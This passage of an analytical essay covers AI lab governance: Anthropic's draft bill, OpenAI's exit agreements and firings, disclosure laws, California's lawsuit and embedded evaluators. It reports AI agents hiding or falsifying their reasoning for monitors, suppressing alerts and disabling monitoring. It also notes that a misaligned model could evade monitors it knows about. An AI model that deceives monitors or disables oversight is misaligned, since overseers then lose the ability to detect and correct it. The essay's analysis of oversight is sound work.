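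Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, so a developer could choose the least demanding one. It also required judges to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Critics pointed out that it didn't require them to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

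The word "imminent" drew some of the sharpest criticism. Wiblin thought even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year might not count as imminent. He found this odd in a proposal from Anthropic, whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25% and has written that AI improving itself "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

Some commentators defended the draft or criticized it more mildly. Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that does AI research. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the bill would allow the government to "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require independent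 evaluation. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft law contradicts Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law, but its critics deny that it does.

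Anthropic had reasons to fear a powerful regulator. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and the suspension that Washington ordered in June lasted nearly three weeks. A leader could sincerely fear both superintelligence and officials who might use a safety law to punish a company they disliked. Wiblin found this fear understandable but suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court as a simple alternative. The draft is therefore weak evidence that Amodei's worry is insincere, and better evidence that protecting the company mattered a lot when Anthropic decided which rules it could accept.

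The leaked draft also fits Sacks's accusation poorly. A company trying to frighten Congress into heavy regulation would be unlikely to write a bill weaker than the existing one, although mild national rules that replace stricter state ones could benefit a large company in another way. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than the draft offered, including testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, and a power to block training when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. He wrote the essay after the backlash, so nobody can tell whether he would have asked for as much without the leak.

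### Promises and exit agreements at OpenAI

Promises are also weak evidence of what a company will do, unless somebody can penalize it for breaking them. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

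By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The original pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew fivefold, the pledge would amount to 4% of it.

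In the same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision and had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents containing such terms with his signature on them. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements and dropped the practice.

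Kokotajlo, who later wrote about secret AGI projects, had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept them, but that expectation made his refusal a costly signal.

The agreements also mean that outsiders would have been wrong to be reassured by the silence of other former OpenAI staff before May 2024, since silence is evidence of contentment only if discontented people are free to speak.

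Current employees can have other reasons for caution. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. According to Wiblin, the researchers said they received weak and differing explanations, and OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but gave no details. The Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested that the firings arose from a leak investigation. Many companies would fire someone for leaking confidential material, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI was punishing concern about safety. But colleagues who don't know what the researchers did wrong may avoid saying anything sensitive.

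### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He thought that people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure around it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he didn't call it fake.

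Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sincerity is hard to doubt, since somebody who only wanted attention could have waited until November. He could still be wrong about the risk, and a researcher on one team may not know everything the company does about safety.

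Two employees who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He cited commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as the reasons for the decision to keep building.

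Hubinger's figure isn't unusual enough to require a commercial explanation. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI with consequences as severe as extinction. Many of those researchers didn't work for frontier developers and had no valuation to protect.

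Zarkesh, who left at about the same time as Coxon, is more generous to Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He believes that an "immense care for the world" drives Amodei, and he gives the company considerable credit for accepting outside evaluators and delaying its next model. His complaint is that sincere concern can justify compromises. If employees think their company is the most likely to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise that helps do so becomes easier to accept.

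According to Zarkesh, this also gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its rivals, because its case for racing weakens if they turn out to be responsible. He noticed the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. His account plausibly explains how a worried company could take large risks without anybody lying. But it relies on one person's view of his colleagues, and a former employee may also want to believe that leaving was right. Zarkesh spent the next three months talking to critics, journalists and people at other companies, so his new surroundings may have influenced him as his old ones did.

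A broader report by Mills (2026), published in *Scoop* on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and said many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. In internal tests, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix such problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

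Some sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and employees at several companies felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us", citing the delay in training its next model. Neither company disputed the description of the models in its quoted reply.

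The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. He may have meant senior researchers rather than the people who run the business. Both claims could also be true of the same people, since an executive can put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still seem out of touch to an engineer who has just watched a model deceive its monitor.

### Who gets heard

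Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few for a workforce of thousands, and Mills also spoke to people outside both companies. Employees who talk to reporters are unlikely to be typical. If 30% of a company's staff were alarmed, and each of them were ten times as likely to contact a journalist as a calm colleague, about 81% of the staff who contacted the journalist would be alarmed. The report is good evidence that there is serious disagreement, but much weaker evidence of how many employees are on each side.

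The July letter is better evidence of how many people are concerned, because more than 1,300 signed it. Most employees of frontier developers did not sign. Some of those who didn't may think the danger is small, while others may be worried but dislike the proposed remedy, fear for their careers or never have seen the letter.

Hiring and resignation also affect what outsiders hear. People who think AGI is harmless may not want to join a company that keeps warning about it, and most people who are sure it will kill everyone will refuse to build it, so Anthropic's recruits probably think it is dangerous but worth building. If employees who change their minds then leave, opinion inside the company will stay much the same, whatever those employees learned. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic. This could mean that employees approve of what they see, or that leaving is expensive and uncomfortable.

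People who do leave may not want to campaign. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and published his farewell letter on the day he left. In a later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he hadn't expected so many people to read the letter, and that he had wanted to say goodbye before "a period of quiet".

The attention a warning receives is a poor measure of its strength. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) notes that people more senior than him had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Readers who knew of those warnings learned less from his argument than from the fact that he gave up shares and that colleagues still working at Anthropic agreed with him under their own names. Whether more of his colleagues speak out depends partly on how well the law protects employees who do.

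## Transparency

Outsiders who depend on departing employees for information learn only what someone was willing to risk a career to reveal. Developers could routinely disclose more, either by choice or because the law requires it. Whether this would make AGI projects safer depends on what they disclose and to whom, since the facts a regulator needs may also be useful to a rival.

### What a developer can disclose

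Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He expected openness to affect both mainly by narrowing the gap between competitors and letting more outsiders take part. Openness might also speed up AI development, but he thought this mattered less.

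When developers publish their source code and scientific results, everyone has the same algorithms, and competitors differ only in computing power and data. As in the race model, a leader with rivals close behind can't take precautions that slow it down without risking its lead. Bostrom's examples were controls that take six more months of work after the AI is otherwise finished, and controls that make the AI run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

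Published research also helps small groups, as Bostrom illustrated with a model he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AGI design lacks three ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of them within some period. Ten researchers who pool their results have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, compared with 0.1% for the lone researcher. If published work leaves only one idea to find, the chances are 65% and 10%, so the team's advantage falls from a factor of about 280 to 6.5. People who distrust large companies may welcome this, but it makes Karnofsky's "basement AI" more likely, at least if the small group can get enough computing power.

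The best argument for publishing code and science is that outsiders may improve safety more than they improve capability. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders could correct that bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it. Bostrom added that an exceptionally careful group might do better to keep less careful people out, but noted that most groups will think they are exceptional.

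Bostrom concluded that openness about code and science is good in the near term but could be dangerous in the last stages of a race to AGI. Results published long before AGI will have spread by then anyway, so a project could start open and close later. But a project that keeps the option of closing can't use its openness as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI, which was new when Bostrom wrote, started open and later closed its frontier models.

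Bostrom discussed data only in a footnote, where he said that sharing data sets is much like sharing code, except that a developer may have to protect its users' privacy. Many data sets are useful only for one application, so releasing them does little to help rivals build better AI. This argument is weaker for language models, which owe most of their abilities to training data. But a description of the data can help outsiders look for faults without giving competitors the data itself.

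Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else. It makes it easier for every developer to build safely, including those who would not have funded the research themselves. Anthropic's release of software for automated alignment research is an example. The condition matters because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots popular.

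Bostrom found that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. Accurate forecasts help a society prepare and direct money towards safety when it is most needed, but news of a capability can make rivals race harder. Forecasts also show a government when it would have to step in to keep control, which makes nationalisation more likely. Publishing the code makes nationalisation less likely, because it leaves less for the government to take over.

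Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals, plans and governance. It should attract support to projects whose aims many people share, and rivals who expect to benefit from a competitor's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. In the race model's terms, openness lowers enmity. Bostrom suggested strengthening this effect by having developers own shares in one another. A statement of goals alone doesn't commit a developer to anything, so it is more useful to know who can dismiss the chief executive. Much of what outsiders know about the limits of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes from the prospectus that securities law required the company to publish.

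### Who hears it

A developer can choose whom to tell about its work. Bostrom mentioned people who would rather inform scientists and officials than the public, citing Europe's quarrel over genetically modified food as a warning. Their opponents think the issue is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

Whether a disclosure makes AI development safer or more dangerous can depend on who receives it. Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model can do a month of AI research in a day. If it publishes this, its rivals learn what is possible and move more of their chips to similar work. In the race model, a leader 0.3 ahead of its rival, with enmity at 0.5, takes precautions at a level of 0.6. If the news lets the rival close half the gap, the leader's level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

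Suppose the company reports the same discovery in confidence to a regulator that also receives its rival's reports. The rival learns nothing, so the lead remains 0.3. The regulator sees how dangerous the race has become and forbids either company to go below a safety level of 0.8. In the two-team example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, this limit on the rival lets the leader take every precaution, which is more than the rule requires, and still win with a score of −0.2 against the rival's −0.3.

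Confidential reporting works only if the regulator has the power to set a minimum standard and the expertise to judge whether a company meets it. The government might also want the capability for itself, as Kokotajlo feared, and a confidential report would then reveal the capability to the wrong people.

An auditor can examine a company's evidence more closely than a busy regulator can, but usually can't stop anything the company does. The public can't check technical claims, but it can vote, sue or buy from another company. Sharing some facts with rivals can also be useful. In the simpler game that Askell and colleagues described, a company may choose to be careful only if it is confident that its competitor will be too. Learning about the competitor's safeguards can give it that confidence, though learning about the competitor's capabilities may only alarm it.

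### Objections to disclosure

Much of the recent debate concerns models that developers use internally, where outsiders see least. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen questions for developers about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise a company could leave out the model it uses most for research because it also sells that model.

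Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four of the questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

They accept that some answers could intensify competition. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing from customers to internal research, its rivals might do the same. They suggest publishing only a summary of such figures, or giving the details to regulators and to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. A company could also tell regulators about a new model immediately and the public after a short delay. These measures work better for disclosing a company's safety record than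 its capabilities, because rivals could infer a breakthrough from any useful summary of it. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent a race either, since a rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI to start work on Navier–Stokes.

Disclosure can also help thieves. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could use a description of its monitors to evade them. They distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from the safeguards that catch particular violations. A developer can usually explain how it trains a model without showing anyone how to get past its monitors. A private test of the monitors by a skilled outsider is more useful than a public description of them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses.

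The objection that companies will write to satisfy the checklist is harder to answer. METR has warned that a company that has to publish what it finds has a reason not to look too closely. The company can also point to a competitor with weaker controls as evidence that its own are good enough. If its answers satisfy the checklist, managers may see no need to do more than the checklist requires. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even their own list might become a ceiling in this way.

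Specific questions are harder to answer with vague assurances. For example, "We take human oversight seriously" doesn't answer a question about what share of training changes an expert reviews. Asking how a developer tested its safeguards also reveals more than asking whether it has any. Companies may be more candid in confidential reviews, because unfavourable findings won't immediately reach the press, but the public then has to trust the reviewer. Companies could still lie. Charnock and colleagues think they have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements stay on record and can embarrass them later, but that will happen only if somebody eventually obtains the evidence.

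### What the law requires

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026. The table combines that comparison with some details from Charnock and colleagues and the thresholds and penalties in the laws. The European column includes the code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

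| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
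| Told to the public | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summary of training data |
| Told to officials | Summary of risks from internal use every three months | Much the same | Safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
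| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff responsible for the gravest risks | None in the act | General EU whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with that office and renew every two years, so New York will have a list of the companies it regulates, which California lacks. According to WXXI News and the legal site Mondaq, registration in New York began in November 2026, ahead of the act's other duties.

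Both states' laws directly address internal deployment. A large developer has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses itself, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. A company could have a model write code for a few engineers in January and run most of the company's research by June, with no obvious point at which the review became mandatory.

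Kwon and Casper found a similar difficulty with timing. Companies don't have to keep an internal model stable for customers, so they can retrain it every day and keep connecting it to more tools. The developer largely decides which changes are important enough to report. If each of 60 daily changes made a model 1% better at some dangerous task, the company might call every change minor, even though together they would make the model about 80% better. The quarterly summary would eventually cover the change, but the state wouldn't receive the underlying test results.

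The European rules cover internal models less directly. The AI Act covers systems that a developer puts into service for its own use, and a recital suggests that building a model into such a system counts as placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would fall under the Act this way, but nobody had tested that interpretation. If it is wrong, officials would not receive the detailed model reports and would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, though companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

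A law can give the government access to a great deal of information and still leave a secret project undetected. For example, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let the government request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the government would have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the company. A company could use a very capable model internally for years without giving officials a reason to ask about it.

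Rules for reporting incidents also have limits. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice a break-in still has 15 days to report it. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only outside a test meant to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's computers that physically harms nobody might not qualify.

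California's protection for whistleblowers is similarly narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which probably leaves out a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. Covered employees are protected when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

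The American penalties are tiny for these companies. In August, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, so a $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of revenue. The European maximum for a company of that size would be at least $1.2 billion. A small fine may still matter if the case exposes a false statement, since the company then has to explain itself to customers and investors.

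### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used broader laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties in SB 53.

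Bonta also accuses OpenAI of secrecy. He opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld the full set of incidents it knew about. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those cases (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

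No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the Hugging Face attack, had published technical and independent reports, and was being sued over a problem that every major developer has. It did publish a good deal, and Bonta used some of it against the company, citing its October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

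The case therefore gives developers conflicting incentives. A company may end up in court if it discloses too little in response to a subpoena, but if it volunteers its failures, it gives prosecutors evidence they would not get from a quieter competitor. Requiring every developer to report in detail would reduce this disadvantage, because the quieter competitor would have to report too.

### The transparency index

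Companies disclose some information that the law doesn't require, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure how much. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, covering matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The fall in scores is probably real but smaller than it looks. The researchers changed many of the indicators for 2025 and graded a different group of companies, so part of the difference comes from those changes. The scores are also a poor measure of how careful a company is. IBM came first with 95 points, but it isn't racing to build the most capable model, and a developer can earn points by describing poor safeguards accurately. The index is more useful for finding out what companies avoid discussing. They disclosed especially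 little about their training data and the effects of their models after release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Disclosure is more useful to both companies and regulators if somebody independent checks it. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model, and that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

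In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that the programmes might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or money, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

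Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

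METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. The evaluators generally can't see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

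Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy, is easier to criticise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but the joint business still gives it a reason not to embarrass Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

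OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI chose four organisations, and each has a limited subject:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and also intends to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
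- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The work could still be valuable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

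But the evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

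Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would therefore know that something was missing, which is better than a silent omission, but they might not be able to tell whether it mattered.

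In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not the stronger pledge from September. His conclusion seems right on the terms published so far, although OpenAI calls the programme only a first phase.

The restrictions on conversation are more troubling because OpenAI fired three researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages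 to outsiders.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Evaluators at AI companies work by agreement, and one that publishes too many unwelcome findings may not be invited back. METR's work at both OpenAI and Anthropic gives it some protection, since people would compare a company that dropped it with the one that kept it. In 2026, Google and Meta joined those two in giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, but that was a single assessment and didn't give METR a permanent presence.

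### What disclosure cannot show

Even an honest report includes only the failures that somebody found. Suppose one company has 100 serious incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. The first would report 80 incidents and the second only 20, although the second had twice as many. The 80 incidents at OpenAI could reflect poor control, a thorough search or both, and outsiders can't interpret the number without knowing how hard the company looked. Evaluators can help by searching the same records, but they may miss a failure for the same reason the company did.

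Even a complete set of accounts wouldn't settle whether a developer neglects safety, since people would still disagree about the risk. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 0.01 percentage points, but accounts can't show whether it does, or how much further another $1 billion would lower it.
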